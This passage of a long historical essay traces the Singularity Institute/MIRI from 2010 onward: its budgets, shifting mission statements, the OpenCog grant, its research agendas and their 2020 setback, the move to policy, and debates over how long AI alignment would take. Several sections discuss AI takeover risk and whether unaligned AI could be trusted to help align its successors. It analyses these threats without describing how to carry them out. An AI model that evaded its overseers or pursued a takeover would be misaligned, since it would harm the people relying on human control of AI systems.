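| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 | $439,831 | Michael Vassar is president; Ben Goertzel steps down as director of research |
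| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 | $430,443 | Muehlhauser and Shulman join as researchers; Muehlhauser becomes executive director in November |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | $752,290 | Vassar leaves |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | $1,778,189 | Yudkowsky is the only full-time researcher on a staff of five |

More money did not lead to more research on Friendliness. In February 2011 the institute had four full-time employees, with salaries of $36,000 to $80,000. Yudkowsky was writing his books, and Anna Salamon was trying to get the institute's ideas into academic publications. Vassar was planning a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet, and Willey ran operations. By this account, none of the four was working full-time on the theory the institute had been waiting for since 2002.

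### What the first plan had asked for

Yudkowsky's initial budget in 2000 was $300,000 for two developers over three years. The institute's income in 2010 alone was three times that, so even after inflation, the institute could easily have paid for the first stage of the original plan if it had still wanted to.

The institute never had the money he thought he would need to finish. Its income from 2009 to 2013 was about $5.8 million. To reach $10 million since its founding, it would have had to raise about $460,000 a year from 2000 to 2008, which seems unlikely given that it held a $10,000 fundraising drive in 2004. Its total over the thirteen years was therefore probably below $10 million, the third of his four funding levels. The top level started at $100 million.

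In late 2011 a LessWrong reader asked what the institute would do with $10 million or $100 million. Muehlhauser replied in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that with $100 million it would hire more researchers and work out how best to spend the money, which he called "a pretty big project in itself". He expected it to make its case to the world's top mathematicians, AI researchers, physicists and formal philosophers, and to hire any it convinced, along with research administrators like Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

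In 2000 Yudkowsky had expected a sum of that size to pay for the whole project, but eleven years later it would pay for a search for people who might know what to do. Muehlhauser also wanted more of much the same kind of people the institute was already trying to recruit. This counts against the idea that the institute had settled for a few exceptional mathematicians because it was poor, although promises about hypothetical money are easy to make.

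The institute's view of its finances changed during 2011, though its income hardly did. In February its staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding. In a May conversation that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited for publication, Tallinn said the institute seemed to have enough money for its current work, but thought it should consider how more could widen the search for answers. By the end of the year Muehlhauser was saying that the institute was short of both researchers and funding.

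In between, the Singularity Institute's first *Strategic Plan* (2011), dated August, set out what the institute would do if fundraising grew by $500,000 and stayed there. It would hire two more full-time researchers, run a two-week summer programme for students with olympiad-level ability, offer large prizes, host professors on sabbatical and hold workshops. If fundraising stayed level, Yudkowsky would finish his books and return to research. In this case, the institute became short of money because it had planned more work than it could fund.

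### The purpose on the tax form

Timelines records how the institute's statement of purpose changed in its annual filings. Until 2006 its purpose was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. In 2007 the institute still meant to build the AI, but it changed the wording to "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" and added that it would also support new research and foster a research community.

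In 2010 the institute changed its first aim to developing "the theory and particulars" of a safe self-improving AI. It kept the aim of fostering a community and added a general aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. *Research Areas* (2011), a page on the institute's website, also puts theory first, followed by tools and then the design and implementation of a system, with most of that last part left for a later phase. The first item under theory is a mathematical account of general intelligence, which the institute said nobody had yet connected with practical designs.

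The 2013 version began with ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", and MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), the filing for 2024, still opens with those words. Building the AI had once been the institute's whole purpose, but in the 2013 version it was the last in a list of activities, to be done only if needed. Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research* gives that item in full: "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals".

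Each change moved the institute further from building an AI, as one would expect if it was learning that the problem was harder. But the filings don't reliably show when it learned this. They continued to give the purpose as creating an AI for four years after Yudkowsky concluded that he wasn't ready to build one. The 2011 strategic plan gave the mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society", but the filings for 2011 and 2012 kept the 2010 wording. Somebody probably rewrote the form when it no longer matched what the institute was doing, which could be years after the institute had decided to change course.

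### OpenCog

From 2008 the institute also supported people who were building an AGI. It had appointed the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as director of research in 2007. A year later it gave a grant to help found OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and Goertzel's company Novamente donated the software and designs it had developed since 2001. Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to write open-source software, funded eleven interns to work on OpenCog in 2008.

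Choosing OpenCog was hard to reconcile with the institute's 2004 promise to wait for a proof of safety and its 2000 decision against open source. The Friendliness theory was still unfinished, so an institute guided only by its estimate of how hard the problem was would have been unlikely to choose this project, even if OpenCog's early software was far too weak to hurt anyone.

Money and recruitment explain the choice much better than new knowledge does. By 2007 the institute had larger donors, and Goertzel could offer six years of existing work. But his role was limited to OpenCog, and Yudkowsky spent the same period writing the Sequences. The institute was therefore paying for two incompatible approaches, building a system right away and waiting for a theory before building one.

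Timelines links the end of the arrangement to Emerson's departure in early 2009 and the institute's declining interest in OpenCog. Goertzel stepped down in 2010 and that October published the essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The break therefore came with a change of leaders and an open disagreement about the danger of AGI, not after a failed test of OpenCog.

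### Giving up the training and the conference

Under the strategic plan, a new organisation would take over rationality training so that the institute could concentrate on Friendly AI. Muehlhauser said that many supporters didn't see the connection between the two, and that separate organisations would let people fund whichever they preferred. In May 2012 the institute announced the new organisation's name, the Center for Applied Rationality.

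Rationality had been good for fundraising. Muehlhauser credited Yudkowsky's fan fiction novel about clear thinking, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, with perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money raised in the summer of 2011. An institute that cared mostly about income would have had good reason to keep the rationality training, although the Singularity Institute did keep the novel's author.

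The sale of the Singularity Summit was a bigger change of direction. In August 2011 the institute wanted to expand the conference and counted it among its main ways of finding money and researchers. In December 2012 Singularity University announced that it had bought the Summit. Joshua Fox approved because he thought the Summit had always been off-topic for the institute.

The institute lost little net income by selling the Summit, which had earned only slightly more than it cost. Receipts from services, which up to 2009 had all come from the Summit, fell from $295,086 in 2012 to $1,203 in 2013. The sale price is unknown. The institute reported $332,324 from sales of assets in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, but ProPublica does not break these figures down, and they may include sales of other assets.

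With both activities gone, the institute spent about half as much in 2013 as in 2012. Several people who had run its events and publicity left around the same time, including its executive assistant. The institute attributed the assistant's departure to its new focus on research. It seems to have given up useful sources of attention to do more of what it thought mattered. The sale may also have made the new focus easier to afford.

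### Comparing the explanations

The institute never built and tested a Friendly AI, so it had no failed experiment to learn from. Muehlhauser thought this was unavoidable: "We can't try an intelligence explosion and see how it turns out." Unlike engineers whose bridge has collapsed, people who change their minds by reasoning have no public event to point to. They can give only their own account of when and why they changed their minds, and their circumstances may have influenced their reasoning without their noticing.

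The timing of a revision is also weaker evidence that a change of leadership caused it than it might seem, because the institute changed leaders so often. Counting its founding, it gained or lost a leader or director of research in seven of the fourteen years from 2000 to 2013. Eleven of the fourteen years either included such a change or came right after a year that did, so a revision on a random date would probably fall close to one.

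**September 2000.** The move from an open-source industry to one private team seems to have come mainly from confidence in a new design that nobody had tried. Yudkowsky thought this design had made the problem easier, so the move does not fit the idea that the institute was finding it harder. A shortage of money does not explain the move well either. The original plan relied on volunteers and outside companies because they would cost the institute little, while a private team would need salaries. Founding the institute that July made such a team possible.

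The institute decided to wait for a theory in late 2002, one of the three years with no change of leadership around the same time. There was no obvious financial crisis, since Reinhart found that the institute's income exceeded its spending in every year from 2002 to 2009 except 2008. It had too little money for a team of programmers, but that had also been true in 2001, when Yudkowsky was still planning to build an AI.

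If Yudkowsky had stopped planning to code because the institute couldn't pay programmers, he would probably have started again when larger donations, including Thiel's, arrived in 2006 and 2007. Instead he wrote essays, and he was still waiting for the theory in 2011. This is good evidence that he really had changed his mind, even though the main account of how he did so dates from six years later. The evidence applies only to Yudkowsky, because the institute spent some of its new money on building AI through OpenCog.

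The cancellation of Flare the following year fits the same pattern. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Yudkowsky had decided the language was "the wrong problem to be solving", and cited such changes of direction as one reason the institute had so few results to show.

**The search for mathematicians.** Both new knowledge and recruitment problems contributed to this revision. Yudkowsky wanted mathematicians because he had discarded his design for a mind, but he chose to look for them by writing about rationality more because of his earlier failure to recruit people directly. The demand for exceptional ability predated both the discarding of the design and the recruitment failure.

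A lack of money can't explain the institute's turn to open-ended research in 2013, when its income had never been higher. The 2011 plan had made workshops conditional on more money, and donations doubled from $664,211 in 2011 to $1,329,419 in 2013. But the institute could have afforded five workshops, at about $5,000 each, in any year since Thiel's first match.

Money had more effect on hiring. The institute put off hiring in 2013 partly because it lacked funds, though it finished the year with enough to cover about two and a half years of spending at that year's rate. A shortage of money for salaries would not make the underlying problems easier or harder to state.

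Recruitment did influence which problems the institute studied. The institute chose mathematical problems partly to attract academics, and the results depended on the ideas that Christiano, Herreshoff and Fallenstein brought. Much of what it learned about the size of the task in 2012 and 2013 therefore came from the mathematicians it had attracted. If it had attracted people with Steinhardt's background in machine learning, it might have spent those years studying how an AI could learn somebody's goals, and ended up with a different, though not necessarily shorter, list of open problems.

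## What the years after 2013 show about the estimates

In 2014 the institute turned the problems from its workshops into a technical research agenda. The announcement, *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, lists Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares as the authors. Fallenstein had worked on the successor problem the year before, and Soares later became the institute's executive director. The agenda's title used the word "aligning" for fitting machine intelligence to human interests, and "alignment" became the usual name for what the institute had called Friendliness.

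One of the institute's main subjects from then on was embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. A traffic AI, for example, runs on a computer in the city it controls. The computer is far smaller than the city, so the AI can't model every driver, and a lorry it sends down the wrong street could hit the computer's power supply. A chess program is outside the board, so it can represent every square exactly and no move can damage it.

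*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) explained that the aim of working on these problems was "deconfusion", which means reaching the point where people can think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Solving them would not directly tell anyone how to build a safe AI. At ten, Soares could not make sense of the idea that eight plus infinity is still infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to leave eight equal to zero. At twenty he had no such trouble, though the best mathematicians of 1700 had been just as confused. He was not a better mathematician than they were, but he had learned clear concepts that later mathematicians worked out. If alignment is like this, a few people could spare everyone else the same effort, but we can't tell how long the first few will take from how fast the others learn.

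The agenda produced results. Soares discussed one at length, logical induction, which is a theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved. A few years earlier, nobody at the institute could write down such a theory. He also reported that he had stumbled across a solution, still unpublished, to the original version of the successor problem. Solving that version had therefore taken up to five years from the 2013 tiling paper, although in 2004 Yudkowsky had considered keeping a goal stable the most straightforward of his three problems.

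The institute also began to forecast its own progress. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions*, Scott Garrabrant took over from Soares in predicting how much progress it would make that year in each of its research areas. People can check such forecasts within a year, unlike most of the earlier estimates. But a forecast of one year's progress gives a finishing date only if the total amount of work is known.

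### Engineers as well as mathematicians

In 2017 the institute started a second programme. By then, much AI research relied on gradient descent, which starts with a network of more or less random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the network's errors. The finished network may work very well without anyone knowing how. The institute wanted different foundations that people could understand from the start and use to aim an AI at a chosen task. It was not trying to beat ordinary machine learning on speed or efficiency.

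This changed the kind of people the institute was looking for. Soares wrote that it had previously known how to speed up its research only with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". Now good engineers could help by writing software to test the researchers' ideas. The institute had set a goal of hiring ten new research staff in 2018 and 2019, and later reported a net increase of two at that point.

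Soares thought more staff would now make a bigger difference, but he also believed that people had to clear up some confusions before they could clear up others. If there were ten confusions that each took two years and had to be resolved in order, the work would take twenty years no matter how many people the institute hired, unless the extra people could shorten the individual steps. He still thought it "very possible" that the institute would resolve enough of the confusions before anyone built AGI.

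The institute also decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares feared that a good theory of alignment might help people build more powerful AI, as probability theory had helped them invent machine learning. He had also found that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about whether an idea might do this. He expected substantial drawbacks, including less outside feedback and more difficulty recruiting. Donors, who had already found the institute's work hard to judge in 2013, would see even less of it.

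### What failed in 2020

The new programme lasted about four years. In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Malo Bourgon (2020), the institute's chief operating officer, quoted Soares's verdict that the project had "at this point, largely failed". Soares meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep working mainly on it. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) more mildly reported "less concrete progress than we expected".

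Soares did not know whether the institute had done the work badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Each explanation leads to a different estimate. If the institute had done the work badly, a better team might succeed with the same theory in about the time originally planned. If the subject was too hard, the same team might need decades. If the theory was wrong, the four years of work had mostly ruled out one approach, and nobody knew how many others there were.

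One of Soares's explanations was that the work was going too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment was. He did not cite a lack of money. Bourgon expected the institute to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, over ten times what it spent in 2013. The institute received about $6.4 million in 2020 and skipped its winter fundraiser because it did not yet have new plans to show donors.

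The verdict applied only to the programme of 2017. Work on the older agenda continued, and Bourgon singled out two pieces of it. Garrabrant had developed a new way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary around it, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had developed a theory of reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities being considered. The institute had tried what its leaders thought was their best idea, with good funding, and no longer believed in it. This did not show that alignment was impossible or that mathematics was useless for it.

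### From research to policy

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced a new strategy, "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the announcement's opening claim that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard".

The official change came in January 2024, by which time Bourgon was chief executive. The institute's first priority became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, its second was explaining the danger to the public, and its third was research. Bourgon wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the institute changed its priorities because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected after the release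 of ChatGPT. He thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of.

In 2012 Muehlhauser thought the most likely date for the first superhuman AI was about 2060, 48 years away. In the autumn of 2023 most of the institute's researchers answered a poll about when AGI would arrive. The median answer was nine years and the average 14.6, with one person answering 52. The two questions were not quite the same, but the time the institute expected to have fell by far more than the eleven years that had passed.

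This weakens the change of strategy as evidence about the difficulty of the problem. If two groups both think alignment will take thirty years of research, the one that expects to have 48 years should do the research, while the one that expects to have nine should try to get more time. The shorter deadline could therefore explain a good part of the move to policy. But Bourgon also wrote that the field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI", so the institute had probably raised its estimate of the work needed as well.

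A colleague disagreed in a footnote to the update, arguing that policy work made sense in the short term, but that the institute was best at research and should continue a substantial amount of it, including more experiments. A reader also objected that the institute would probably have little influence on politics but would discourage people from doing technical work.

### More time, or cleverer people

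Since then the institute has described the time it needs as longer and longer. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI (2024) wrote that it wanted governments to stop frontier AI for "a very long time". That December, MIRI (2024) judged that progress had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". In *The Problem*, MIRI (2025) wrote that it could "easily see it taking multiple generations of researchers" to find a way to align a superintelligence, an AI that substantially surpasses people at everything.

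That is the nearest thing to an effort estimate in the institute's recent work. It gives no headcount, but if we guess a hundred researchers and 25 years per generation, two generations of work come to 5,000 person-years. A similar guess puts the "multi-genius-decade" of 2010 at 30 to 90 person-years. Alongside the two-generation estimate, the institute wrote that it would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human was still two decades away, so by its own figures the research would take more than twice the time available.

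The institute thinks more money would not close the gap, because it doubts that a well-funded crash programme could recognise a correct solution. Whoever chose the experts would need to be an expert to choose well, since many people have strong incentives to exaggerate the promise of their own proposals. The managers would also have to be willing to reject every proposal they received. The institute thinks too few people could do this. It had the same problem in 2012, when it wanted a few exceptional mathematicians but had no proven way to identify them.

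In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book makes the claim in its title conditional on the builders using "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding, a condition MIRI (2025) quotes in its account of the year. The book therefore allows that the problem may be solvable, but not that the present field is close to solving it. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the book's website, describes the problem as probably solvable in principle but far beyond what today's researchers could solve "on the first critical try". It adds that perhaps "smarter humans would have a shot".

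Yudkowsky has gone further. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes his guess that ordinary alignment researchers with a hundred years to work would end up choosing "a plausible-sounding non-solution" that kills everyone. In October 2013 he had said there was very little that people could not do in 200 years. The two remarks don't strictly conflict, but his main concern in 2013 was that people needed more time than they would get, whereas he now thinks a hundred years would not help unless the researchers were cleverer, because they would not notice their mistake.

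The proposal is to make some people much more intelligent, for instance by biological means or by running a copy of a human brain on a computer, and let them solve alignment. The website favors starting with people because they share basic values and can usually follow one another's reasoning. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) argues that making people more intelligent would probably help, because making them less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one.

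The argument shows at most that enhancement would help, and even that is open to doubt. Cleverer people might solve alignment sooner, but they might also build AGI sooner, and which effect is larger depends on who is enhanced and what they work on. The argument also doesn't show how much cleverer anyone would have to be, or how long enhancement would take. One reader of the 2024 update thought that copying a brain or seriously enhancing one was many decades away. In 2004 the institute had argued that AI would take fewer resources, but it has now returned to an alternative it passed over then.

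Other people who take the danger seriously think the institute has become too pessimistic. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls an AI takeover plausible but argues that the case for putting its probability above 98 per cent is much weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares claim. If that is right, present methods may need improving rather than replacing, and the remaining work could take far less than several generations.

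### The institute's money in 2025 and 2026

MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025. Its communications team had about seven full-time staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI supported only "a small amount" of in-house alignment research. For 2026 it projected $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, but most of that research was on how governments could halt AI.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported two large gifts from early 2026: $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. These came on top of $3.4 million from its winter fundraiser and roughly tripled its reserves. MIRI spoke of new hires and ambitious plans rather than a return to technical research, and in December 2025 it had said that it planned to expand its efforts to alert the world in 2026. If it had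 given up technical research for lack of money, the gifts should have brought that research back.

From 2019 to 2025 the institute spent a total of between $42 million and $51 million. That is far above the $10 million level in Yudkowsky's first budget, from 2000, but below the $100 million at which he thought success was definite. By the end of that period the institute was asking the world not to build a superintelligence.

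### How companies built AI instead

Under the early plans, a small group would write an AI by hand. Yudkowsky still held a version of this view in his 2008 debate with Hanson, where he borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement". He thought an AI project much like those of the day would find some deep insights, work on them for a while, and produce a program clever enough to rewrite itself.

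One of his reasons was that a person's genes fit into less than a gigabyte, so the design of a mind can't be very large. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel accepts that this figure may correspond to a program of about ten million lines. But even if such a program exists, the main obstacle to finding it could be computing power rather than insight, because a short program can take a lot of computation to run.

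The strongest systems of 2026 come from large companies that spend enormous sums on computers and data. Their engineers write a program that trains a network, and the training produces the abilities. The institute now describes modern AIs as "grown", not designed. In its early plans, the institute was right that people would not have to write every part of a mind by hand, but it expected a seed AI to do the rest on modest hardware, so it left out most of the cost.

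This difference also affects safety work. In the 2001 design, the programmers would build a goal system and give the AI some doubt about its stated goal. Companies that train a network can reward or penalise what it does, but the institute argues that they have no method for giving it a particular goal or checking that it has one. It compares training to evolution, which selected people only for passing on their genes but left them with a taste for junk food. In 2010 the institute had hoped for strong guarantees because computer chips are so predictable. Chips run trained networks just as predictably, but that helps little when nobody can read a goal from a network's numbers.

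In 2013 Yudkowsky was relaxed about a trained vision system but worried about the parts of an AI that choose actions, which companies now train too.

By 2018 Soares had also given up an assumption behind the institute's hope of building AGI first. He thought people could build it by trial and error without understanding concepts such as "optimization", just as evolution had produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Safety would then still require a good theory, but having one would give little advantage in the race to build AGI.

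The number of people working on alignment stayed small for a long time. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, from around 2023, counted about seven researchers on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, in a company of about 400. The author thought OpenAI wanted to hire more but could not find enough great researchers. In July 2023 the company announced a new team for aligning superintelligence, then disbanded it ten months later after several resignations, according to MIRI. The table compares these figures with the institute's own.

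| Date | Group | People or money |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | The institute, as planned | 2 developers for three years, $300,000 |
| 2004 | The institute | 2 confirmed members of the Friendly AI team |
| March 2014 | The institute | 3 Friendly AI researchers |
| 2020 | The institute | Just over $7.4 million for all its work |
| About 2023 | OpenAI | About 7 researchers on scalable alignment, out of 400 staff |
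| 2026 | The institute, as projected | $2.3 million for research, mostly on governance |

After AI had become a large industry, the alignment team at OpenAI, a leading company, was still about the size the institute had once imagined for the whole project. The figure covers one team at one company and is too old to describe the field today.

### Garfinkel's case against Yudkowsky's record

Garfinkel wrote his essay in 2022, after Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post, because he thought many people were accepting Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom on trust. He listed several of Yudkowsky's dramatic predictions and considered two of them clearly wrong: that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably wipe out humanity, and that the institute's small team had a substantial chance of building AGI before 2010.

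As further evidence about the second, he quoted the institute's recruiting page for seed AI programmers, where Yudkowsky described a trade-off among the depth of the theory, the project's length, the number of people and how clever they must be. A deeper theory would save time and allow a smaller team, "but those few people will have to be brilliant". This explains how the institute could cut its headcount while asking for rarer people. It also means that if the theory was shallower than Yudkowsky thought, the project needed more people and more time than he had allowed.

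Garfinkel called his next three examples more disputable. He thought Yudkowsky had been far too sure in 2008 that progress would be sudden and local and would need little computing power. He also thought Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for the danger of AI as nearly decisive, although they had important gaps, and had relied too heavily on theorems about how a consistent agent must behave. Garfinkel found that Hanson's emphasis on computing and data in the 2008 debate fitted the following decade better. But Hanson had not foreseen modern machine learning either, and had praised a project that now looks like a dead end.

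Several readers objected that the first two examples were unfair because Yudkowsky was only about twenty. One compared using them to criticising somebody's school essays, and pointed out that Yudkowsky had publicly disowned his opinions from that time. Reflecting later on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel rejected the comparison because few people of twenty conclude that a new technology will soon kill everyone, found an organisation to prevent it and spend years working there. He also thought the old prediction was strikingly similar to the current one about AI. The objection reduces the weight of the earliest examples, but Yudkowsky was in his late twenties when he debated Hanson.

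The other main objection was that anyone's record looks bad if a critic picks only the failures. Garfinkel had called his examples "cherry-picked" in the essay, but had not said how he picked them. He later explained that while reading old papers and mailing lists, he had formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky at every stage, and he had written down the first cases that came to mind. He then realised that he could not show they were representative. Looking back, he thought he should have either argued properly for his conclusion about how far to trust Yudkowsky or presented the essay only as some evidence on the matter.

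Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought the essay measured the wrong thing. He argued that people who open up a new subject will make mistakes that cautious people avoid by never making large claims, so "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but preferred to correct for that and still give his ideas a lot of weight. Garfinkel replied that having original ideas and judging probabilities well are different abilities. An effort estimate depends more on judging probabilities well.

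The record does not show whether the current estimate is too low or too high. If Yudkowsky tends to underestimate the work, as he did with the private team of 2001, even several generations may be too short. But the work may be easier than he now believes if his tendency is to make dramatic claims too confidently, as Garfinkel argues. The examples from 2000 and 2001 are consistent with both tendencies.

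### AI systems as mathematicians

AI systems now prove major theorems, the kind of work the institute once wanted a few exceptional people to do. A LessWrong commenter has argued that alignment theory might take 20 or 50 years without AI, but that AI could make years of progress in weeks or months.

The institute doubts that people can safely rely on AI to solve alignment. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book, says that researchers turn to AI because they do not feel able to solve the problem themselves. But an AI that could solve a deep problem on which the best human researchers are stuck would have to be "smart enough to be dangerous". People would then be relying on an AI they had not aligned to tell them how to align the next one.

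This objection is stronger against an AI that designs the whole solution than against one that proves a theorem it is given. A computer can check every step of a proof, so it doesn't matter much whether the prover is trustworthy. But it can't check in this way whether the theorem describes what people need. Dai made this point about security proofs in 2011, and it applies equally to proofs by machines.

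In 2011 Yudkowsky guessed that 95 per cent of the difficulty was in finding the right theorem and 5 per cent in proving it. If he was right, an AI that proved every theorem instantly would remove only a twentieth of the difficulty. Soares took a similar view in 2018, writing that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle" and that the institute was still confused about how to name this one.

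The 95 per cent figure may be too pessimistic, because people find out what to prove partly by proving things. At the November 2012 workshop, the researchers spent most of their time ruling out versions of Christiano's idea. An AI that could rule out each version in minutes would have let them try many more. Such an AI would help much less with a question that nobody can yet state mathematically, such as what a person would want if they knew more.
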